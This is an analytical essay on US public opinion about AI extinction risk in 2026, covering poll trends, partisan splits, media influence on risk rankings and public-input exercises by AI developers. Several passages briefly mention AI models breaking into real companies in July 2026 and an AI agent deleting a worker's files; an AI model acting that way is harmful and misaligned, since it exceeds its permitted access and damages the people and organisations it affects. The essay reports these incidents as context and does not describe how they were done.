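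The post had more than 115 million views by the next day and more than 150 million by the afternoon of September 10, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it for Fortune. Far fewer people read it, since one person can account for several views and many scroll past. Broadcasters soon took up the subject. A week after the resignation, NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) examined whether AI could wipe out humanity and described fears of it as surging. The radio programme On the Media followed on September 19 with *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

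More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but Coxon's travelled further and arrived in a different political climate. Coxon may also have been easier to believe. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making its technology sound powerful (*Scoop*, Axios, 2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the following week in which about half of Americans thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

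Forlini complained that Coxon had left readers anxious without telling them what to do. If the earlier research on fear and nuclear films applies here, such a warning should increase worry more than action.

### The same questions before and after September 8

Measuring whether people had become more worried after the resignation requires a repeated question, because a single poll only measures how worried they were when it was taken. YouGov (2023) asked Americans on April 3, 2023, how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has repeated the question several times. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest annual series, which began in 2021 and covers feelings about AI in general. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* contains the only series in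 which respondents have to bring up AI without being prompted.

The table gives field dates where possible, because a poll's publication date can mislead. The September reading from Quinnipiac came out on September 30.

| Question | Earlier readings | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race; YouGov | 46% (April 3, 2023); 43% (November 20, 2023); 36% (November 27–December 3, 2024); 37% (March 2025); 43% (June 27–30, 2025) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
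| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives; Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025); 55% (March 19–23, 2026) | 53% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life; Pew Research Center | 37% (2021); 38% (2022); 52% (2023); 51% (2024); 50% (June 9–15, 2025); 52% (June 22–28, 2026) | No reading |
| AI does more harm than good; Gallup, with Bentley University | 40% (2023); 31% (2025); 39% (May 4–11, 2026) | No reading |
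| Name AI among three possible causes of human extinction; Existential Risk Observatory | 7% (December 2022); 12% (April 2023); 15% (April 2024); 24% (December 2025); 34% (August 2026) | No reading |

Quinnipiac's question gives the cleanest comparison, and the answers barely changed. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, the 95% interval for the change in the share expecting more harm runs from roughly −6 to +2 points, which rules out a large rise. That share had risen from 44% to 55% before the summer.

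However, people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse, so Quinnipiac's question about daily life would not detect that change. Quinnipiac also asked about human survival, and 73% were concerned, but its release includes no earlier figure for comparison. The daily life result is good evidence that Americans did not turn against AI in general in September, but weak evidence about fear of extinction.

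Concern in YouGov's polls that AI could cause human extinction has fallen as well as risen. It fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) interviewed 1,989 adults, and to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. By June 2025 it was back at 43%, up 6 points from March. YouGov puts the June survey's margin of error at about 4 points, so two surveys of that size need to differ by nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from March is barely above that threshold. The 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is larger, but the samples also changed, from 20,810 adults in a single day to about 1,100 over several days.

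In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers with those from 2023. Concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If a quarter of adults are liberals and concern stayed the same among everyone else, national concern would have risen by about 5 points over those three years. The comparison can't show how much of that rise happened in September.

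None of these repeated questions required a choice between AI dangers. Quinnipiac did ask people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, but only once, so the result can't show whether events in September changed which danger people put first.

Polling trends on jobs give some idea of whether fear of extinction grew at the expense of other worries. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Among workers polled by YouGov, however, the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. The share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35% from July 2023 to June 2025, so two years of stories about AI and layoffs evidently didn't make workers more worried about their own jobs or hours. Nothing in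 these polls suggests that concern about extinction displaced concern about jobs.

### Thinking of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The question does not name AI. The Observatory counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology".

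The share who named AI rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in August 2026. Each figure comes from only 300 people, so chance could account for part of the rise. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how far it typically varies from one random sample to the next, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the sample size. To compare two surveys, we add the quantities inside the square roots:

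- December 2025: 0.24 × 0.76 / 300 = 0.00061
- August 2026: 0.34 × 0.66 / 300 = 0.00075

They add up to 0.00136, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points.

The same calculation, again with 300 people per wave, gives an interval of about −2 to +8 points for the rise from 12% to 15% between April 2023 and April 2024, so chance alone could explain it. For the whole rise since December 2022, from 7% to 34%, the interval is about 21 to 33 points, which is too large a change to put down to chance.

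The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster than before. It grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. But both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If that sample happened to contain too few people who think of AI, the first rate would be too low and the second too high. The 95% interval for the change in pace runs from about −0.3 to +1.9 points a month, so awareness may have been growing at a constant rate.

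These intervals assume random samples, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, the survey website that Hoes and Gilardi also used. People who earn money there spend a lot of time online and may have heard more about AI than other Americans. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little by itself. These problems would matter less for the trend if they biased each survey by about the same amount.

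Another difficulty is that people can list only three events. In December 2022, many of them had recently lived through the worst of a pandemic. As that memory faded, some may have replaced pandemics with AI on their lists without changing their view of AI. People who name AI also don't necessarily think it is likely to cause extinction, since even those who consider extinction almost impossible are asked for three causes.

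The last survey took place after the July break-ins but before Coxon resigned, so his warning did not contribute to the rise to 34%. More people were already thinking of AI as a threat to humanity before the September coverage began. When Otto reported the 24% figure for the Observatory, he still thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely. A new survey on the same question would be one of the best available ways to measure the effect of the September coverage.

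### How worried people were in September and October

For the Politico poll, one of the quickest, the firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online on September 13–15, less than a week after the resignation. Among them, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The Economist and YouGov polled Americans on September 18–21, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

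Most people who wanted the pace of AI development to change preferred slowing it to stopping it. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development; 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continued development. Some of that 48% would presumably have picked a slowdown if Public First had offered one, so the 48% and the 30% don't show that the polls disagree.

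In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked on September 10 whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question measures belief rather than worry, so the answers aren't comparable with the American ones on concern. After that week of warnings, YouGov reported that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so worry rose in Britain too.

There is much less evidence on whether the concern lasted. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 Americans for ABC News and The Washington Post on October 9–13 and found that 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it was extremely good. Some people therefore had strong views about AI a month later, but without an earlier poll for comparison, we can't tell whether the September warnings caused them.

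The Ipsos figures appear in a November 16 article by Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which compares five surveys. The other four surveys had finished by July 19, before Anthropic began disclosing its incidents, so the article as a whole does not show opinion in November. No pollster seems to have published October or November answers to an extinction question it had also asked before September. Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem covers October, and answers about technology remained at 1% or less.

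Earlier episodes suggest that some of the worry about AI will fade. Americans thought more about nuclear war for only a few weeks after *The Day After*, and the policy effects of Battiston and colleagues' statements about automation were gone two months later. The worry could last longer if new incidents keep AI in the news.

Roser included only surveys with randomly recruited participants, because panels that anybody can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such survey, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov and the Observatory both use panels that anybody can join. The surveys with the best samples have tracked feelings about AI in general, while the series on extinction come from these open panels. Careless answers may explain some of the 17% who called the destruction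 of humanity almost certain.

### The news or the events in the news

Suppose concern about AI escaping human control rose from 40% in June to 50% in September. That 10-point rise could include people who changed their answers for different reasons. One person learned that AI models had broken into real companies and reasonably concluded that developers can't fully control them. Another knew about the break-ins in July and thought little of them, but by mid-September she had seen Coxon's warning so often that it was the first thing she thought of when a pollster called. A third saw neither story and became worried when an AI agent at work deleted his files.

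The effect of the news is hard to separate from the effect of the events, partly because almost nobody would have heard about the break-ins without news reports. No poll from 2026 can show whether the same events would have changed opinion as much with half the coverage, or whether the same amount of coverage would have changed it without the events. The break-ins, the companies' disclosures and the warnings followed one another too closely to separate their effects, and new stories about the incidents were still appearing while pollsters were conducting their surveys. The Observatory mentions faster progress in AI, the summer's incidents and the media attention together when it guesses why awareness rose.

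The year 2023 is a rough comparison because it had many warnings but no break-ins of this kind. Between YouGov's surveys in April and November of that year, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction and Britain held its AI Safety Summit. Concern about AI ending the human race was 3 points lower in November than in April, so coverage of warnings alone apparently left no lasting increase. This is weak evidence, because concern could have jumped in June and fallen back before November. The April survey also came shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, so concern may already have been unusually high.

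In a live conversation hosted by The Argument before the summer, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters think more about AI. The July incidents were a mild version of such a crisis, and they could have made a familiar warning more believable. If so, the events and the coverage strengthened each other, and it would make little sense to attribute some of the 10 points to the events and the rest to the coverage.

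If a survey was under way on September 8, researchers could isolate the effect of the resignation by comparing people interviewed in the days before it with people interviewed in the days after. Both groups would have known about the break-ins, so a sudden difference would have to come from Coxon's warning and the reaction to it. Pollsters who conduct interviews over long periods may already have such data without having checked it for a shift.

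Researchers could go further with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a plain account of the break-ins, Coxon's warning, both or neither. If the warning had an effect only among people who also read about the break-ins, reach alone would not explain why this warning caught on when earlier ones had not. Many participants would already know both stories, which would make every effect look smaller, so the experiment would work best in a country where the stories got little coverage.

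### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, YouGov found that American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen 19 points and was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives. Even if YouGov interviewed only 330 liberals each time, the margin of error would put the rise among liberals between about 12 and 26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

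Other questions show a gap too, but its size varies widely. In the table, a positive gap means more concern on the left. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Question and date | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned AI will end humanity, 2023; YouGov | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| Same question, September 2026; YouGov | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | +17 |
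| More concerned than excited, 2023; Pew | Democrats 46% | Republicans 59% | −13 |
| Same question, June 2025; Pew | Democrats 51% | Republicans 50% | +1 |
| Same question, June 22–28, 2026; Pew | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | +7 |
| Concerned a technology will end the human race, by March 2026; YouGov | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | +9 |
| At least a moderate risk AI could destroy humanity, September 13–15, 2026; Politico | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | +10 |
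| Risks of AI very serious, September 18–21, 2026; YouGov | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | +24 |

The parties disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% supported a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters. The gap is widest in the share who called the risks very serious.

The partisan split also began before September, though that month's coverage may have widened it. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, but Pew figures in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) show the two parties equally worried by June 2025. That October, Clearer Thinking found that politics had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. By June 2026, before the break-ins, Democrats were more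 worried than Republicans.

Partisans may be taking cues from President Trump, who has made AI development a priority and dismissed warnings of extinction. This fits the timing, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, the parties were equally worried five months into Trump's second term, and Democrats were more worried a year later. It could also explain why conservatives' concern about extinction did not change. The same events may have alarmed them too, but Trump's reassurance offset the effect. However, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, so dislike of Trump can explain only the later part of their rise.

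Liberals may instead distrust the people who would have to control AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. But 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, which suggests that they did not distrust regulators in general. A Democrat and a Republican could agree about what AI systems might do and still differ in how worried they are, because only one of them expects the government to intervene. The effect of this distrust is hard to separate from the influence of Trump's statements, because he also leads the government that Democrats distrust.

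Differences in news sources are a less convincing explanation. Liberals may have seen more stories about the break-ins and the resignation, but Allaham and colleagues found that, up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. Nobody seems to have repeated that count for 2026.

The disagreement over extinction may reflect broader attitudes toward AI. Pew's September 2026 report on the parties found that Democrats had also become more worried than Republicans about AI and jobs. Someone who has come to dislike AI because of layoffs, or because of the executives who run AI companies, may give a gloomier answer to any question about it. Age could also matter, because young Americans are more liberal than older ones and the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026.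 Pollsters could check the effect of age by comparing liberals and conservatives of the same age in data they already have.

Trump's position is the explanation that best fits the timing, but no study has tested it against the others. YouGov keeps a standing panel, so it could start by re-interviewing the people it polled in 2023. That would help show whether people who were already liberals have become much more worried or whether worried people have started to call themselves liberals.

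Next, liberals and conservatives could read the same account of the July break-ins with one of several randomly chosen endings. In one version Trump dismisses the danger, in another he takes it seriously, and a third mentions no politician. If his cues cause the split, the gap should be widest in the first version and narrowest in the second. Another ending could announce that a body independent of the administration would supervise AI companies. If distrust of the government causes the split, this ending should calm liberals more than conservatives. If liberals had simply heard more of the news, conservatives should become more worried after reading the third version, and liberals should hardly change.

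Such an experiment needs a large sample. Comparing two endings among liberals and conservatives involves four groups, and even with 1,000 people in each, the margin of error on any change in the gap between liberals and conservatives would be about 6 points either way. Comparing party supporters in Britain would be a cheaper check, because the centre-left Labour party is in government there. If Labour supporters are much more afraid of AI ending humanity than Conservative supporters are, distrust of whoever holds power can't be the whole explanation, although British voters' opinions of Trump could also affect their answers.

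## Whether media influence weakens the public's claim to set priorities

If a month of warnings can push extinction up the public's list of AI dangers, and a month of layoffs can push it down again, an AI developer might ask why anyone should follow the list. The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public's ranking of AI dangers depends on what the media have covered recently.
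2. The amount of coverage a danger gets does not track how large the danger is.
3. A ranking that would have been different under different coverage carries little authority.
4. Developers and governments should therefore give the public's ranking little weight.

Suppose a company asks two similar towns which AI failures it should prevent first. For a month, one town's newspaper has covered the death of a teenager after long conversations with a chatbot, and the other's has covered layoffs at an insurance firm. The first town ranks children's safety highest, and the second ranks jobs highest. Chatbots and the job market are the same in both places, so the company seems to have learned more about what the newspapers covered than about AI.

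### Answers made up on the spot

Research on unstable opinions gives the first premise some support. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, roughly 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

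He explained this by suggesting that some people hold firm opinions on an issue and the rest answer more or less at random. If a share *s* hold firm opinions, all of them take the same side twice, and so does half of everyone else by chance. Since 65% of people took the same side twice, *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65, so *s* = 0.3, and only about 30% of people would have a firm opinion on a typical question. This model fitted one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business, almost perfectly. It fitted the others less well, probably because some people had changed their minds.

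People who answer polls at random don't fit the sceptics' argument well, though, because their answers don't follow the news. In a large poll, random answers mostly cancel out, so the overall result barely changes from month to month. For the first premise to hold, answers must shift together in the direction of the coverage.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have conflicting reasons for favouring either side of an issue, and answer survey questions from the reasons that come to mind. Recent events or earlier questions bring some reasons to mind more easily. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing if they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness,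 since it contained no information about Soviet journalists. Likewise, a mother who worries about both her job and her son's chatbot could sincerely name whichever was in that morning's news.

Other researchers reply that people have stable attitudes, which vague survey questions measure badly. Zaller also later qualified his own account in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), which says that his influential 1992 book understated opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. Some of these opinions don't appear in polls until an event brings them out.

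The first premise therefore holds better for some AI dangers than for others. Converse found that opinions were steadier on matters close to people's lives, such as jobs, and among people who had shown concern about a subject without being asked. American workers' worry about their own jobs stayed level through two years of stories about AI and layoffs. Extinction is more remote and fewer people bring it up unprompted, so coverage probably affects answers about it more.

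### Apples, radon and nuclear power

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) makes the best-known argument that publicity can make people's fear of a risk disproportionate to the danger. In an availability cascade, people express a fear, and others find it more plausible as they hear it more often, then repeat it. Some join in because they assume others know something they don't. Others keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous.

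One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used preliminary rodent tests to predict that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to take apple juice to a toxic waste dump. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By then growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that some scientists still defended the original warning.

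Public fears can change how governments spend money. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked workers' exposure to chemicals and indoor radon, a radioactive gas, at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls around the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first. Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, reports that most of the agency's budget went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public considered it urgent.

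The second premise is plausible as a general rule but hard to apply to AI. Critics of the Alar scare could compare it with an official estimate of the risk. Nobody has a comparable estimate for loss of control, so nobody can show whether existential risk's 7% share of news about AI harms was too large or too small. Coverage might even correct an earlier mistake, since Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often draw attention to serious, neglected problems.

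An incident can also deserve more coverage than its damage alone would justify. Slovic points out that a train crash may kill many people but reveal little about the safety of trains, while a minor fault in a poorly understood technology may be an early sign of disaster. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 may similarly matter more for what they showed about developers' control over their models than for the harm they did.

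Cascades may explain less than Kuran and Sunstein think. They use nuclear power, which France accepts and many Americans fear, to show that similar countries can reach different beliefs about the same risk. But in a survey Slovic describes, the French were at least as worried about nuclear power as Americans were, though more accepting of it. They saw a greater need for it, had more trust in the people running it and were more willing to leave the decision to experts.

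### Being informed and being manipulated

Taken literally, the third premise would disqualify almost every belief. Someone who learned from a newspaper that smoking causes cancer might have believed otherwise if newspapers had ignored the research. Her belief is still a good one, because the coverage gave her evidence.

News informs people when it gives them accurate and relevant evidence. It manipulates them when it changes their minds by a method that would stop working if they understood it, such as faking a video or hiding a sponsor. One way to tell the difference is to explain to someone how a story reached her and what it left out. If the story informed her, she should mostly keep her view.

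The Alar campaign would have partly failed this test. The Natural Resources Defense Council planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that shoppers couldn't avoid it. The warnings all rested on one report, but hearing the same warning from ten outlets feels like hearing ten confirmations. A shopper who knew they had a single source should have become less certain. The group may well have believed its figures. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs" and note that their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. Campaigners who warn about AI and companies that advertise its benefits could both fit this description.

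A story can also inform people about one thing and mislead them about another. A father who reads an accurate article about Adam Raine's death learns how badly a teenager's conversations with a chatbot can end, but he may overestimate how often such deaths happen. A developer could take seriously his view of how bad such a death is and ignore his guess about how often it happens.

Many scholars treat framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent or easy to manipulate. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, questions whether the evidence supports this. In another 2001 paper, *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman found that a frame changed participants' opinions when they thought it came from *The New York Times*, but not when they attributed it to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Following a reliable source is a sensible way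 to judge something you can't check yourself.

But people may call a source credible because it is on their side. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who said what?*, found that a frame swayed readers only when its source shared their ideology. Liberals and conservatives were both as ready to oppose a Ku Klux Klan rally on grounds of public safety as to support it on grounds of free speech, provided the argument came from their own side. If people judge AI warnings this way, they may care more about the messenger's politics than the messenger's knowledge of AI.

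Hearing both sides limits the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it. In *Framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, Chong and Druckman argue that earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing because they usually showed people a single frame or none. In their own experiments with competing frames, the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. But a strong frame is one that people find convincing, and it can still be wrong.

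The third premise is reasonable only if it is narrowed to the claim that a ranking loses authority when coverage changed it by means other than evidence. An ordinary poll can't show how often that has happened. A person who still puts extinction first after reading a good rebuttal has a better claim to be heard than someone who has seen only the warning, but the poll counts them equally.

### The experts' own surroundings

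A developer that discounts the public's ranking of risks has to rely on someone else's, probably its own staff's or outside experts'. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

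| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |

Experts and the public were both most concerned about inaccurate information. The experts were much less concerned than the public about jobs and human connection, which most affect people's working and private lives.

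Experts may be less worried because they know more. They were far more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce truck-driving jobs (62% compared with 33%), perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. But someone who builds language models isn't necessarily an expert on employment or loneliness, and three-quarters of these experts expected to benefit personally from AI.

The experts also disagreed among themselves in ways that technical knowledge doesn't obviously explain. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The survey can't show that working for a company makes people trust companies, since people who distrust them may prefer universities.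 It also represents only the experts who replied.

Slovic reports similar differences in other fields. Women in the British Toxicological Society were much more likely than their male colleagues to rate risks to society as moderate or high. In a survey of 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards, about 30% of the white men rated the risks extremely low. They were richer and better educated than the other respondents and trusted the authorities more. They were also more likely to say that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent (32% against 21%). Slovic suggests that such men see less danger because they control many technologies and benefit from them, though the survey was not designed to test this.

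This doesn't make experts' opinions on technical questions as unreliable as everyone else's. Salaries and shared assumptions influence experts, but so do experiments and colleagues who look for mistakes. Still, the influences on experts are a reason to doubt that discounting the public's views would leave a ranking free of outside influence.

### Which questions belong to the public

A ranking of AI dangers depends on questions of both fact and value. How likely developers are to lose control of an AI system in the next ten years is a question of fact, even though nobody knows the answer. The questions of value include how much of that risk we should accept in return for faster medical research, who should bear it, and which harms matter most.

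Kuran and Sunstein separate questions of fact from questions of value, and reach a milder conclusion than the sceptics. They call public opinion a "highly problematic basis" for regulating risk, and they want officials to defer to scientists on purely factual matters. But they think democracies judge better than experts how much a risk matters. For example, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, a government could reasonably start with the power plants, because people may care whether the victims chose the risk as well as how many die.

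The public has authority on such questions because it will live with the consequences, and nobody else has a better right to accept a serious risk on its behalf. That authority doesn't depend on knowing more than experts, and media influence does not remove it, just as governments still count the votes of people who have seen misleading advertisements. Sceptics can fairly reply that an election needs to give every vote the same weight, while a company has no duty to obey a poll. Kuran and Sunstein likewise give most weight to values that people still hold after they have thought about them and understood the facts.

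Slovic argues that experts' risk measures also depend on value judgments. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths from accidents in American coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs coal might say mining had become safer, while a union leader might say the opposite. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to the young. With AI, counting deaths would rank job losses and teenage loneliness low, while counting the people affected could put job losses first. Looking only at the worst possible outcome would put extinction first. Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power" because an engineer who picks one of these measures has already partly decided which risks come first.

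People can rank risks differently from experts even when they have a rough idea of the death toll. When researchers ask members of the public to estimate annual deaths, the answers are somewhat like the technical estimates. But people's ratings of risk depend more on other features, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. It is reasonable to care about these features, and death counts leave them out.

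Kuran and Sunstein object that the public's seemingly richer judgement often comes from the distortions of a cascade. They are probably right in some cases, but only evidence about each case can show which. Some answers are also better than others, even though the choice of measure depends on people's values. For example, coal mines had fewer accidental deaths per ton in 1970 than in 1950, regardless of what anyone valued.

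### A small chance of extinction or certain job losses

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. One would reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction this century by a tenth. The other would save 500,000 jobs that would certainly disappear without it.

The value of the first programme depends heavily on the starting risk. If that risk is 1%, the programme cuts it by a tenth, to 0.9%, which saves an average of eight million lives in a population of eight billion. If the risk is one in 100,000, cutting it by a tenth saves an average of 8,000 lives. The public has no special authority over which figure is right, and a month of headlines could easily mislead it. If the job losses are less certain than the government thinks, that is also a factual mistake, and an economist is better placed than the public to spot it.

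Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction, however, and deciding what to do about their disagreement involves values. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Doctors and judges both expect to make mistakes, but they differ on which kind is worse.

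Price thinks wrongly dismissing the risk of extinction would be a far worse mistake than wrongly taking it seriously. He suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The usual objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a big enough catastrophe, however improbable. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't show how many jobs a country should give up to make extinction slightly less likely.

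Even if everyone agreed on a starting risk of 1%, they could choose different programmes. The first programme has a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. One voter may refuse to let half a million people lose their jobs for so small a chance of preventing extinction, while another may think that the loss of all future generations outweighs any number of jobs. Neither has made a factual mistake, so an AI researcher has no more right to decide than either voter. But a national poll leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born, who also have a stake in preventing extinction.

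The government's description of the programmes could also affect the choice. Kuran and Sunstein describe a "certainty effect", in which people value a cut in risk from 1% to zero more than a slightly larger cut from 2.1% to 1%. The word "certainly" may therefore make the jobs programme more attractive than its numbers justify. A careful survey would include several descriptions of the same choice to test whether people's answers changed.

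A survey of which AI risks the public puts first could ask about facts and values separately. Two people may both put extinction first, one because recent headlines convinced her that it is 30% likely, the other because he thinks even one chance in 10,000 is too much. An AI developer with better evidence could reasonably discount her estimate, but would need a different kind of reason to overrule him. The survey could ask each person how likely they think extinction is, then which programme they would choose if the risk were 1%.

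## How public-input exercises collect priorities

How much risk to accept from AI is partly a question of values, so developers have begun to ask the public such questions. Malkin and Alnemr review projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Most of the best-known exercises are about how an AI system should behave, and few are about which dangers to work on first. An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, since someone may want chatbots to be honest and polite and still think job loss is the worst thing about AI.

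News coverage can affect a public-input exercise at several stages. People who follow AI news may be more likely to volunteer, and organisers may take their list of risks from the same news. The fieldwork may fall in the week of a scandal. If participants receive a briefing, the coverage may also have influenced the people who wrote it.

### A vote on which risks come first

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes one of the few public-input exercises about the dangers of AI. The project, a US non-profit that organises public consultations on AI, recruited 1,000 Americans in June 2023 who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI promised to consider the results and respond. Participants saw pairs of statements about making AI safe for the public and picked the more important one in each pair. They could also add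 their own statements. The final vote included 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. In the top one, a participant wished for people to understand AI fully, because relying on something they don't understand is dangerous. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, including 11 types of harm. Of these 11, misuse scored highest and dangers from advanced AI, such as a takeover, came third. Social and economic effects, including job loss, came sixth, and users' wellbeing came tenth. A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners was among the five lowest-scoring of the 136 statements.

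The vote took place within weeks of the May 2023 statement on extinction, and more than a year before Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test of October 2025, children came second and extinction last. The difference between the two results matches the change in coverage, but the exercises used different methods, and the statement about attachment in the 2023 vote didn't mention children. Participants in that vote weren't simply repeating headlines, because a proposal to regulate AI models like nuclear weapons came third from the bottom even though the extinction statement had just compared AI with nuclear war. Putting the same 136 statements to a new sample would show how much of the 2023 ranking has lasted.

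The organisers removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling" in AI at all. This makes the results easier for a developer to use but leaves out people who don't want the technology. In Verasight's May 2026 poll, 18% of Americans chose a ban on AI.

OpenAI sent the vote to some ChatGPT users and met six participants at a roundtable. OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation. The rest of its response mostly listed projects already under way, and it announced no specific change.

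### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles such as choosing the most respectful response. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let members of the public write one. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The invitation was about how a model should behave, so a participant who feared job loss had no obvious place to mention it.

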